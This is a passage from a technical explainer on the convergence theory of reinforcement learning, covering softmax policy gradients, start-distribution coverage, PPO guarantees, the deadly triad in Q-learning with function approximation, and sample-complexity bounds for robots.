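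In the proof, the small learning rate ensures that no update lowers the value of any state. The values have an upper limit, so they must converge. Suppose they converge to less than the optimum. Then some action in some state has an advantage that stays positive forever. The gradient goes to zero, but the agent's share of time in that state does not, because μ is positive everywhere. The action's probability must therefore go to zero. But a positive advantage raises the action's own parameter at every update, so its probability can go to zero only if the parameter of some other action goes to infinity. The hardest part of the proof shows that gradient ascent cannot produce this combination.

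The theorem assumes exact gradients. An exact gradient averages over all states and actions using their true probabilities, so computing it takes complete knowledge of the rewards and transitions. Someone with that knowledge could also find the optimal policy by value iteration. The theorem shows that exact gradient ascent does not get permanently stuck at a suboptimal policy, but it does not show that an agent can learn the optimal policy by trial and error.

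The theorem also gave no rate of convergence. Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved one in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). Under the same conditions, with a learning rate of (1 − γ)³/8, the shortfall after t updates is at most a constant divided by t. They also proved a lower bound of the same form, so the dependence on t cannot be improved for this method. The constant contains a factor of 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives to an optimal action in any state at any time during the run. The proof shows that c is positive, because the optimal action's probability never reaches zero and tends to 1. But c may be very small, and if it is 0.01, the factor multiplies the bound by 10,000.

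### How the start distribution replaces exploration

Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. The softmax theorem contains no such requirement. In its place is the condition on μ, which works through a simple inequality:

d(s) ≥ (1 − γ) μ(s)

If training episodes start in each state some of the time, the agent will visit every state whatever its policy, because it spends at least the first step of each episode in the starting state.

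The corridor robot that moves right 1% of the time in each cell had almost no gradient when every episode started in A. If somebody instead starts it in a randomly chosen cell each episode, the gradient for moving right in C becomes more than 400 times larger. The robot can then learn to move right in C, which makes moving right worthwhile in B, and after that in A.

Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, assume that all starting states are equally likely. They remark that this assumption, a common one in this literature, "obviates the need for exploration". The agent doesn't have to find distant states itself because a simulator, or a person carrying the robot, puts it there.

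Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the coverage condition is necessary. Mei and colleagues showed that it is necessary for MDPs in general, using a counterexample in which every action leaves the agent in its current state, so each state is a separate problem. If μ omits a state, the gradient for that state's parameters is always zero, and the policy there never changes. This failure is mild, because the policy can still be optimal in every state where training starts, and an agent starting in those states never reaches the omitted one. Mei and colleagues left open whether coverage is necessary in unichain MDPs, where, roughly, no policy can split the states into separate regions that the agent never leaves.

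A more worrying case is a state that the agent can reach from the start but almost never does. Agarwal and colleagues measure this difficulty with the distribution mismatch coefficient, which is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time an optimal policy spends in a state to the probability that training starts there. If an optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state where 1% of training episodes start, the coefficient is at least 10. If training never starts in that state, the coefficient is infinite.

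For policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves, Agarwal and colleagues proved that the shortfall is at most the coefficient times a gradient-based measure of how steeply the expected reward can still rise, divided by 1 − γ. If the coefficient is finite, every stationary point is therefore optimal. The robot that always moves left does not contradict this result, because the coefficient is infinite when an optimal robot passes through B and C but training never starts there.

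The coefficient also enters the rate. For gradient ascent on these probabilities, the number of updates that suffices for a shortfall below ε is

64 γ S A / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²) × (mismatch coefficient)²

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With three states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a coefficient of 1, this comes to about 35 billion. Doubling the coefficient quadruples it. Such figures are upper limits, and a later proof has reduced the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε, as Cen and Chi (2023) report in their survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*.

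### A chain with almost no gradient

Agarwal and colleagues also showed that an infinite coefficient can do real damage. In their example, H + 2 states form a chain, and every episode starts at one end. One of four actions moves the agent forward and the others move it back. Only the far end pays a reward, of 1 per step. The discount factor is H/(H + 1), so the agent takes account of rewards about as far off as the chain is long. If the probability of moving forward is below 1/4 in every state, the length of the gradient is at most

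(1/3)^(H/4)

The proposition applies to this first-order gradient only when H is about 562 or more. With H = 600, the bound is (1/3)¹⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷². Yet the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum, where the maximum possible value for any policy is 601.

Suppose the agent starts with a 24% chance of moving forward in every state and uses the learning rate from Agarwal and colleagues' result above. This gradient is so small that raising any of these probabilities to 25% would take more than 10⁷⁸ updates. An ordinary computer would never reach 25%, because it stores numbers to about 16 digits and each update would be lost to rounding.

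The agent in this example tries every action in every state with reasonable probability, and all the states are connected, so it would satisfy the condition of infinite visitation. The gradient is still useless, because the agent reaches the reward only after a long run of correct moves. Agarwal and colleagues point out that methods that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states, such as R-MAX, solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially in its length.

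### Slow convergence with good coverage

Even when coverage is no problem, softmax policies can take a long time to correct an early mistake. The simplest case is a bandit, a task with only one state. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent on a bandit with three actions that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, using a learning rate of 2/5. They compared two initial policies, both of which took the worst action 94% of the time:

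| Initial probabilities (best, second-best, worst) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | Close to the optimal policy after 100 iterations |
| 0.01, 0.05, 0.94 | More than 7,000 iterations to leave a suboptimal corner |

In that corner, the agent takes the second-best action almost every time. The first update already moves the policy towards that corner. From the second starting point, the average reward is 0.149, so the best action has an advantage of 0.851 and the second-best has 0.751. The gradient multiplies these by the actions' probabilities, 0.01 and 0.05, which gives 0.0085 for the best action and 0.0376 for the second-best. The second-best action's parameter therefore grows more than four times as fast.

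Once the second-best action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9 and the best action's advantage has shrunk to about 0.1. The best action's probability is also very low. If it were 0.002 and the worst action's were almost zero, one update would raise the odds of the best action against the second-best by only 0.016%. Each gain makes the next slightly larger, so the agent does eventually come to favor the best action.

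Starting with equal probabilities avoids this problem in bandits. For K actions and the same learning rate, Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall is then at most 5K²/t after t updates, or 45/t for three actions. In tasks with many states, however, even equal probabilities are not enough. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes an MDP in which the method needs at least

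(c₁/η) × S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

iterations to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, on a task with rewards between −1 and 1. Here S is the number of states, η is the learning rate, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The agent has exact gradients, all starting states are equally likely, the initial policy is uniform, and no state has more than three actions. The exponent is itself exponential in 1/(1 − γ), so the bound grows extraordinarily fast as the agent becomes more far-sighted.

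The MDP contains a chain of key states that the agent has to learn in order. Li and colleagues show that the time to learn each one is at least roughly the time for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state took 1,000 updates, the state two places later would take at least about 32,000, and continuing two places at a time, the next would take 5.6 million and the one after that 13 billion. While the agent is still learning one state, the probability of the optimal action in the next can shrink, and the longer this lasts, the more that probability has to recover.

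Agarwal and colleagues had conjectured that plain softmax might converge exponentially slowly in some quantities, and this result goes further than that conjecture. It is a worst case, though, and requires γ above 0.96 and at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ)⁶ states. For γ = 0.97, that is already more than a billion times the constant. Li and colleagues do not give values for the constants, so the formula does not give a number of iterations for a particular task.

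Changing the algorithm can remove the slowness. One remedy, entropy regularization, adds a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random, which stops probabilities from collapsing. Agarwal and colleagues had proved a polynomial rate only for a harsher penalty, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, and had asked whether the more common entropy bonus would also give one. Mei and colleagues proved that it gives a much faster rate, with the shortfall decreasing exponentially in the number of updates. However, this shortfall is measured against the best policy for the modified objective, which still takes some wrong actions because the bonus rewards randomness. According to Cen and Chi, the loss in ordinary reward is at most the strength of the bonus times log A, divided by 1 − γ.

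The other remedy is the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to allow for the way that parameters affect probabilities. For tabular softmax policies, each update simply adds to every parameter

η/(1 − γ) × A(s, a)

The two factors that slowed plain softmax, the share of visits and the probability of the action, cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, 2/((1 − γ)² ε) iterations are enough to bring the shortfall below ε. For γ = 0.97 and ε = 0.07, that is about 32,000 iterations, however many states there are and wherever training starts.

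### When the agent learns from its own actions

A real agent does not have exact gradients. It takes an action, sees a reward, and updates its parameters using that one sample. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) found that this reverses the ranking of the two methods. They studied bandits with positive, noise-free rewards. To compensate for seeing only one action's reward at a time, the agent divides that reward by the probability of the action it took. The sampled natural policy gradient then adds η × reward / probability to that action's parameter and leaves the others unchanged.

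Suppose there are two actions that pay 1 and 0.5, the learning rate is 1, and the agent starts with equal probabilities. If it happens to take the worse action first, that action's parameter rises by 0.5/0.5 = 1, and its probability rises from 50% to 73%. If the agent takes it again, the probability becomes 84%, and then 91%. The chance that this goes on for ever is

0.5 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 × … ≈ 0.24

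So about one run in four never tries the better action. Mei and colleagues proved more generally that the agent has a positive probability of committing permanently to any given action, however bad.

Plain softmax also favours whatever the agent has just done, but its updates shrink as that action becomes more likely. After the agent takes action a and receives reward R, the parameter of a rises by η(1 − π(a))R. The factor 1 − π(a), which also makes plain softmax slow with exact gradients, is close to zero when π(a) is close to 1. In the same example, three bad choices in a row raise the probability of the worse action to 62%, then 71%, then 76%. Because the updates shrink, the chance of trying the better action after n such choices in a row is roughly 1/n. These chances have an infinite sum, so the agent is certain to try the better action eventually.

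Mei and colleagues proved that such a trade-off is unavoidable in their setting. An algorithm with no outside information about which action is best can converge to the optimal policy with probability one, but no faster than 1/t, and any algorithm that can converge faster has a positive probability of never reaching that policy. They suggest training several copies of a fast learner, so that with high probability at least one succeeds.

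### Constant learning rates

Their analysis left out noise in the rewards. *Small steps no more* (2025) includes this noise and proves a stronger result for plain softmax. In a bandit with bounded random rewards, the sampled algorithm converges to the optimal policy almost surely at any constant positive learning rate, provided no two actions have the same mean reward.

A constant learning rate violates the Robbins-Monro conditions, and in Q-learning it would leave the estimates fluctuating indefinitely. A softmax policy can still converge because its updates shrink as the policy becomes more deterministic. Convergence therefore does not always require a decaying learning rate, though some proofs rely on one.

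The proof shows that the agent must take at least two actions infinitely often. If the agent takes an action only finitely often, the probabilities of that action over all steps have a finite sum, which keeps its parameter bounded. If the agent took only one action infinitely often, all the parameters would stay bounded, so every action's probability would stay above some positive level. The agent would then take the other actions infinitely often too, which is a contradiction.

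Now suppose the agent takes the best action only finitely often. Among the actions it takes infinitely often, the worst eventually has a lower reward than the policy's average, so its parameter drifts down and has an upper bound. The best action's parameter is finite, so the ratio of the two actions' probabilities is bounded. The agent then could not take one infinitely often and the other only finitely often, so it must take the best action infinitely often. The rest of the proof rules out the other actions one by one, starting with the worst. This step needs a strict ranking of the actions, so it does not handle ties.

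The guarantee is asymptotic, like the theorem for Q-learning, and a large learning rate can greatly delay convergence. The same paper reports simulations of a bandit with four actions, using ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. All the runs at rates of 1 and 10 converged quickly. At a rate of 100, one run in ten was still far from optimal at the end, and at 1,000 three were. In each of these runs, the agent had begun to choose a wrong action almost always early on. Still, the previous theorem for constant learning rates would have required a rate below 0.00007 on this task, far lower than the rate of 10 at which every run converged quickly.

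The result still appears to require that actions have distinct mean rewards. This matters because two actions often have the same effect in practice. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies whose actions share parameters, under conditions on how they share them, but it is also about bandits.

For tasks with many states, the guarantees for sampled gradients are weaker. Klein, Weissmann and Döring (2023), in *Beyond Stationarity*, observed that very little was known about whether such methods reach a global optimum. They proved convergence for tasks with a fixed number of steps, again assuming a start distribution that covers every state, and obtained better bounds by training the last step first and working backwards. Lu and colleagues noted that several earlier proofs set the learning rate using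 facts the agent could not know, such as which action is optimal. Their version needs no such facts and uses learning rates that decrease exponentially. The number of updates grows roughly as 1/ε³, so halving the permitted shortfall ε takes about eight times as many. The proof also assumes uniformly distributed starting states, so it does not show that an agent that always starts in the same place will find a distant reward.

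### Guarantees for PPO

Most practitioners don't use these algorithms in their plain form. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is among the most widely used methods in robotics, game playing and language model training. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then makes several updates from that batch. A second learned component, the critic, estimates the values that PPO uses to compute advantages.

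When an agent reuses a batch, the data after the first update come from a policy it no longer follows. PPO reduces this mismatch by clipping. It computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and once the ratio has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours, say above 1.2 for an action with positive advantage, that sample stops contributing to the gradient.

Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat each batch as one correct gradient step followed by increasingly inaccurate ones. They prove that the error of a step is at most proportional to the distance the parameters have moved since the agent collected the batch. With C batches, K updates per batch and exact versions of the gradients, the smallest squared gradient during training is at most

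2Δ₀ / (ηCK) + η² (K − 1)(2K − 1) R²G² / 6

where R and G are constants of the problem. With one update per batch, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the classical bound for gradient ascent. With more, collecting further batches shrinks only the first term, and the second shrinks only if the learning rate does. Halving the rate divides the second term by four but doubles the first. The bound concerns the size of the gradient, so it guarantees an approximately stationary point and not an optimal policy. Their version of clipping is also slightly simpler than the usual one, and they assume a critic whose errors are bounded.

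*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the critic's learning in the analysis. The critic has to track a policy that keeps changing, while the policy relies on the critic's estimates. The paper bounds both the gradient and the critic's error, up to a floor that depends on the batch size, the clipping and how far the policy drifts between batches. If these settings tighten on a suitable schedule, the bounds fall as T^(−2/5), where T is the number of updates, so halving them takes between five and six times as many updates.

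Su and colleagues assume in their proof that the probability of every relevant action never falls below a fixed minimum. This is a substantial restriction because an optimal policy usually gives the wrong actions zero probability. They also state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted PPO with neural networks.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), which deals with the later stages of training language models, proves global convergence for a version of PPO without clipping, in which the updates on each batch approximately maximise a regularized objective. The proof compares the result of each round with the parameters that would reproduce an idealised update exactly, so it relies on a policy class flexible enough to contain them.

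## What happens when a neural network replaces the table

Nearly all the theorems so far assume a table with a separate number for every state or state-action pair. A robot with a camera and joints cannot keep such a table. Even a camera with 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰ images (about 10³⁰), and joint angles vary continuously. The robot has to use function approximation, which means computing its values or action probabilities from a limited set of shared parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. One update then changes the outputs for many states, including states the robot has never visited. This makes it possible to learn from limited experience, but the convergence proofs rely on updates that leave the table's other entries unchanged.

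The simplest kind of function approximation is linear. Each state-action pair has a fixed list of numbers called features, φ(s, a), and its estimated Q-value is a weighted sum of them, with the parameters θ as weights. Q-learning then becomes

θ ← θ + α [target − Q(s, a)] φ(s, a)

A table is the special case in which each pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. A neural network learns its features along with the weights.

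### Why errors can grow

The tabular proof relies on the Bellman operator, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A network with shared parameters usually cannot represent the table that the operator produces. The agent can at best move to the closest table the network can represent, meaning the one with the smallest squared difference averaged over the pairs the agent visits. This second step, called a projection, can increase the largest error by more than the Bellman step reduced it.

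*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with a 1997 example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that has two states and one parameter, w. The first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. All rewards are zero. The estimated values are w for the first state and 2w for the second, so w = 0 makes both estimates exactly right.

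Suppose w = 1 and γ = 0.99, so the largest error is 2. The Bellman operator replaces both estimates with 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which reduces the largest error slightly. But one parameter cannot give both states the value 1.98. If both states count equally, the best fit is w = 1.188, which makes the estimates 1.188 and 2.376. The largest error has grown from 2 to 2.376, and every further round multiplies it by 1.188.

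Learning in small steps does not prevent this. If the agent updates only the first state, the target is 2γw, the current estimate is w, and the update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

For any γ above 1/2, the factor in square brackets is greater than 1. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1 it is 1.098, and w grows about 11,500-fold in 100 updates. In a table, the first estimate would converge to 0.99 times the second. Here, raising the first estimate raises the second by twice as much, so the target rises faster than the first estimate does.

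Smaller learning rates only slow the growth. Rates of 1/n satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions, yet w still grows more than 750,000-fold in a million updates. The conditions require the rates to sum to infinity so that a tabular agent can eliminate its initial error, but here that requirement ensures that the error grows without limit.

Updating the second state moves w back towards zero, but only slightly. At the same settings, each update multiplies w by 0.996, so it takes 24 of them to undo one update of the first state. An agent that follows the transitions stays in the second state once it gets there, so it makes enough of these updates for w to converge to zero.

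### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto named the combination behind such failures the deadly triad. It consists of:

- function approximation
- bootstrapping, which means that the agent's targets include its own estimates
- off-policy learning, in which the data come from a different policy than the one whose values the agent is estimating.

Removing any one of the three prevents divergence in the two-state example. A table would store the two estimates separately. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the total reward received, which is zero. With on-policy data, the agent would update the second state often enough. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the divergence arises because bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective, since each update also changes the targets. It adds that temporal-difference learning with linear features converges when the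 data is on-policy. Q-learning, however, is off-policy by design, because its targets assume greedy actions while the agent explores.

Leemon Baird published the best-known counterexample in 1995. Its usual textbook version has seven states, eight parameters and no rewards other than zero. The agent estimates the values of a policy that always moves to the seventh state, but it trains on all seven states equally often. The parameters grow without limit at any constant learning rate, even when the agent averages out all the noise. They could represent any table of values for the seven states exactly, so projection would change nothing and more capacity would not help. The problem is in the updates, because correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

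Baird's remedy was to define a fixed measure of error and follow its gradient. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, a 2024 paper on convergence proofs, calls two later methods, gradient and emphatic temporal-difference learning, the most important solutions for estimating the values of a given policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues observed in 2018 that such remedies had mostly not been extended to neural networks and that few practitioners used them.

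### How often deep Q-networks diverge

The deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play many Atari games from screen images although it combines all three elements of the triad. It stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them, so much of its data comes from policies it no longer follows. To find out why this works, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so true values had to lie between −100 and 100. They counted a run as "soft-diverging" if its estimates left that range.

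No run diverged without bound, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning soft-diverged. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves similarly if we add a second learnable parameter, u, which changes the estimates to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). These estimates grow at first, then converge to zero.

The rate of soft divergence depended heavily on the amount of bootstrapping. When plain Q-learning used one step of real reward before relying on its own estimates, 94% of runs soft-diverged, compared with 21% when it used ten steps. Sampling surprising transitions more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. With plain Q-learning, larger networks soft-diverged more often than small ones (67% against 53%), even though they tended to play better. Van Hasselt and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting larger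 networks to behave more like tables.

DQN's standard safeguard is a target network, a copy of the main network that supplies the targets and changes only occasionally. The variants that used one for this purpose were the most stable, but it does not always prevent divergence. In the two-state example, w moves towards 1.98 times its last copied value, so with enough updates between copies, each copied value is nearly double the previous one.

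Runs with impossible estimates generally had poor scores. In some runs, the agent still played reasonably well with estimates of around 1,000, probably because the inflated values kept the actions in roughly the right order. The experiments are good evidence that unbounded divergence is uncommon in DQN on Atari games, but they do not show that the estimates converge. Each run also lasted only about 20 million frames.

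### What is proved for linear Q-learning

Q-learning still converges with some forms of parameter sharing. For example, an engineer can divide each joint's range into bins and store one value for every combination of bins and action. Each update then changes only one number, and replacing the values in a bin with their average cannot increase the largest error. However, the choice of bins limits how accurate the result can be.

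With general linear features, Q-learning may have nothing to converge to. If it does converge with shrinking learning rates, its limit must solve the projected Bellman equation, so applying the Bellman operator and then projecting must leave the estimates unchanged. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that this equation may have no solution or several, and they give a condition that rules out both problems. For a given set of greedy actions, an averaged update multiplies the parameter error by a matrix, which changes whenever the greedy actions do. If the error would shrink exponentially even under the worst possible sequence of these matrices, the equation has exactly one solution and the averaged updates converge to it.

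The effect of the learning rate now also depends on the size of the features. Lee and Lim describe a task with one state, one action, zero reward and γ = 0.9. With a feature of 10 and a learning rate of 0.5, each update multiplies the parameter by −4. A small enough learning rate prevents this divergence, but no positive learning rate does so in the two-state example.

*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) proves an earlier theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy that tries every action, and that the features meet conditions that later work describes as very difficult to verify.

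Sean Meyn later let the training policy depend on the estimates instead. In *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) and *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*, he analysed a smoothed version of ε-greedy exploration. The agent usually picks actions with high estimated values, with probabilities that change gradually as the estimates change, and occasionally picks at random. If this policy is close enough to greedy, the projected Bellman equation has a solution, and with probability one the parameters eventually stay within a fixed bound. Being nearly greedy helps because the data then come from almost the same policy that the targets assume, so learning is nearly on-policy. Meyn left open whether the parameters converge.

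In general, they need not converge to the right answer, as Mehta and Meyn showed in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026). With a single parameter, the same kind of exploration does guarantee convergence to some solution of the equation. For two parameters, Mehta and Meyn constructed a cost-minimisation task with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75. The features can represent the true Q-values exactly, but the equation has two solutions and the learning process can converge to either. From a starting point that Mehta and Meyn chose to show this, 500 runs split about equally between the two. Starting from one of the states, the policy from the wrong solution has an expected discounted cost of about 6.6, compared with 2.9 for the optimal policy.

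Exploring at random would have worked better in that task, because it leaves only the correct solution. But Mehta and Meyn also give one-parameter examples in which a fixed random policy leads to no solution, or to two, with the parameter diverging to infinity from some starting points. With linear features, the choice of exploration policy can therefore determine whether there is a limit and which one the agent reaches, whereas in the tabular theorem any exploration that visits every pair often enough leads to the same limit. Mehta and Meyn suggest training several times and keeping the policy that performs best.

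SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that uses the agent's actual next action. Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that SARSA's parameters may oscillate forever but cannot diverge.

### Policy gradients with shared parameters

Policy-gradient methods lose fewer of their guarantees. The policy gradient theorem holds for any policy whose probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, and the classical argument for reaching a nearly stationary point does not need a table either. But the proof that goes from stationary to optimal fails when actions share parameters. In the tabular softmax case, each action has its own parameter, and a positive advantage always raises it. With shared parameters, an update that favours one action can make a better one less likely.

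Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, demonstrated this on bandits with four actions that pay 9, 8, 7 and 6. The policy has only two parameters, and each action has two features. They ran exact gradient ascent and the natural policy gradient on three arrangements of the same features:

| Features of the actions paying 9, 8, 7 and 6 | Plain softmax | Natural gradient |
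|---|---|---|
| (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) | Reaches 9 | Reaches 9 |
| (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (2, 0) | Stuck at 8 | Reaches 9 |
| (−1, 0), (0, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) | Reaches 9 | Stuck at 8 |

In the second arrangement, the scores of the two best actions depend on the same parameter with opposite signs, so raising the score of the action with reward 8 by one point lowers the score of the best action by two. Once the agent almost always takes the action with reward 8, small changes to the parameters mostly shift probability to the actions with rewards 7 and 6, so the policy is at a local maximum.

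The results depend on the order of the actions, not on how well the features fit the rewards, since the fit is about equally poor in all three arrangements. The natural gradient in effect fits the rewards by least squares, and Mei and colleagues proved that it reaches the optimal policy if and only if this fit ranks the best action first. In the second arrangement, the fitted scores are 4, −2, −1 and 2, and the best action ranks first. In the third, they are −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2, so the action with reward 8 ranks first instead of the best one.

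Plain softmax policy gradient converges to the best action if some weighting of the features ranks all the actions correctly and the features meet a second condition, which prevents some actions from dominating others. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* includes an example with three actions in which the features reproduce the rewards of 12, 8 and 4 exactly, yet gradient ascent from some starting points never reaches the best action. Without any conditions on the features, there can be exponentially many suboptimal local maxima.

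These results concern tasks with a single state. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends the theory to linear features in MDPs whose states and actions may be continuous, as a robot's are. It proves that the shortfall decreases exponentially, but it treats learning as a continuous flow along the gradient instead of a series of updates from samples. As in the tabular version, the shortfall is measured on an objective that includes an entropy bonus.

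### What remains unproved for deep networks

A neural network whose earlier layers are frozen is a linear approximator, so the linear counterexamples apply to networks too. Any theorem that guarantees convergence for deep Q-learning must therefore assume something more about the network, the task or the training data.

Another option is to change the algorithm. Meyn describes Zap Q-learning, which rescales each update using the inverse of an estimated matrix and can converge even with nonlinear approximation. The matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with a million weights requires inverting a matrix of 10¹² entries at each update. A newer variant, Zap Zero, avoids the inversion, but the theory for both still requires a training policy that does not depend on the current estimates. Mehta and Meyn say nobody has verified the conditions for Zap's convergence in Q-learning,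 even with linear features, although numerical results are encouraging.

DQN, as van Hasselt and colleagues ran it, violates the assumptions of all these theorems. It uses a nonlinear network, a replay memory, a periodically copied target network and an exploration policy that depends on its current Q-value estimates, and its step size never shrinks. Its record on Atari games gives reason to expect it to learn well on similar tasks, but these theorems do not guarantee that it will approach the optimal Q-values.

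For policy gradients with deep networks, classical theory still guarantees approximate stationarity if the objective is smooth and the gradient estimates are sound. Mehta and Meyn consider the theory of actor-critic methods, which combine a policy gradient with learned value estimates, far stronger than that of Q-learning. But they warn that the currently popular versions reduce noise in the gradient estimates by making them biased, so the original justification no longer applies. Su and colleagues' guarantees for PPO also do not cover its unrestricted form with neural networks.

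## Why a real agent cannot visit every state often enough

Most of the guarantees proved for tables don't hold for neural networks. They would hardly help a robot that used a table either, because visiting every entry just once would take longer than recorded history.

### Counting the states

A typical robot arm has seven joints. If its software distinguishes 100 positions for each joint, the arm has 100⁷ = 10¹⁴ configurations. At 100 control steps a second, visiting each one once takes 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years, even if the arm never repeats a configuration.

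The state also has to include each joint's speed, since a moving arm and an arm at rest respond differently to the same command. With 100 speeds per joint, the number of states rises to 10²⁸. An object on the table adds three coordinates for position and three for orientation, which multiplies the count by 10¹². The theorem also requires enough visits to every state-action pair, and if each joint can speed up, slow down or hold its speed, there are 2,187 actions in every state.

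A coarser grid looks like an easy way out. Ten positions per joint give only 10⁷ configurations, which the arm could visit in 28 hours (though ten speeds per joint bring the count back to 10¹⁴). But a coarse grid treats different states as if they were the same. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, give a bound on what this can cost. When Q-learning runs on a continuous state space divided into bins, the resulting policy's total discounted cost exceeds the optimum by at most

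2C / ((1 − γ)² (1 − γK))

Here C is the most that the cost of one step can vary within a bin, and K is the factor by which one step can spread two nearby states apart. For γ = 0.99 and K = 1, the bound is two million times C. If each step costs between 0 and 1, no policy's total discounted cost can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless C is below 1/20,000. If the cost rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the range of one joint, that joint would need more than 20,000 bins. The real loss may be much smaller than this worst case, but an informative guarantee requires a finer grid than the one that takes 32,000 years.

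The numbers are even larger for a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Its state is the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens, but a training run that generates 10¹² tokens visits at most 10¹² states. The text only grows within a response, so the model can return to a state only by starting again from the same prompt and choosing the same tokens.

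Policy-gradient methods have the same problem because their guarantees depend on the start distribution. Suppose every training episode starts with the arm in a random configuration. Every configuration then has a positive probability, as the softmax theorem requires, but it is only 10⁻¹⁴. If an optimal policy spends 1% of its time in one configuration, the distribution mismatch coefficient is at least 10¹². The bound of Agarwal and colleagues contains the square of that coefficient.

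### Finite-time theorems

The classical Q-learning theorem describes an infinite run, and a theorem about finite runs might ask for less. For an agent that learns from one continuous stream of experience, the standard result comes from Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* They assume a fixed exploration policy, rewards between 0 and 1, and a constant learning rate chosen to suit the length of the run. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of steps that suffices to bring every estimate within ε of the truth, with high probability, is

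1 / (μ_min (1 − γ)⁴ ε²) + t_mix / (μ_min (1 − γ))

The term μ_min is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its least-visited state-action pair. It is unrelated to the start distribution μ. The mixing time t_mix is roughly the number of steps after which the agent's state no longer depends on where it began.

The shares of all the pairs add up to 1, so 1/μ_min is at least the number of pairs. The arm with 10¹⁴ configurations and only two actions has 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs. With γ = 0.99, Q-values can be as high as 100, so an error of ε = 1 is 1% of that range. The first term alone comes to 2 × 10²² steps. At 100 steps a second, this takes about six trillion years, more than 400 times the age of the universe.

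Even so, with a discount factor of 0.99 at 100 steps a second, this arm takes account of rewards only about one second ahead. Looking ten seconds ahead requires γ = 0.999, which multiplies the first term by 10,000 if ε stays the same. The calculation also assumes perfectly even visits. An arm that receives random commands will reach some postures much less often than others, which lowers μ_min and lengthens the run.

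This bound shows how many steps are enough, so a better algorithm or a sharper proof might manage with fewer. Chen and colleagues present a limit on how much fewer. They show that for any algorithm, there is some MDP with S states and A actions on which it needs, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at least

S A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples to be reliable. This holds even if the agent has a simulator that supplies samples of any pair on request.

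The proof uses a family of tasks that are hard to tell apart. Every state but one gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent stays there. Each action has a small chance of moving the agent to the last state, which gives no reward and has no exit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, one action in each rewarding state keeps the agent there with probability 99.70%, and the others with probability 99.66%. The Q-values are about 77 and 75, so an algorithm accurate to within 1 must identify the better action in each of these states. Distinguishing such similar probabilities takes thousands of samples.

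The proof gives explicit constants, so we can apply it to the arm. An algorithm that takes 7,700 samples of each of the arm's 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs fails with probability at least 1/4 on at least one of these tasks. At 100 samples a second, collecting these samples would take about 490 million years.

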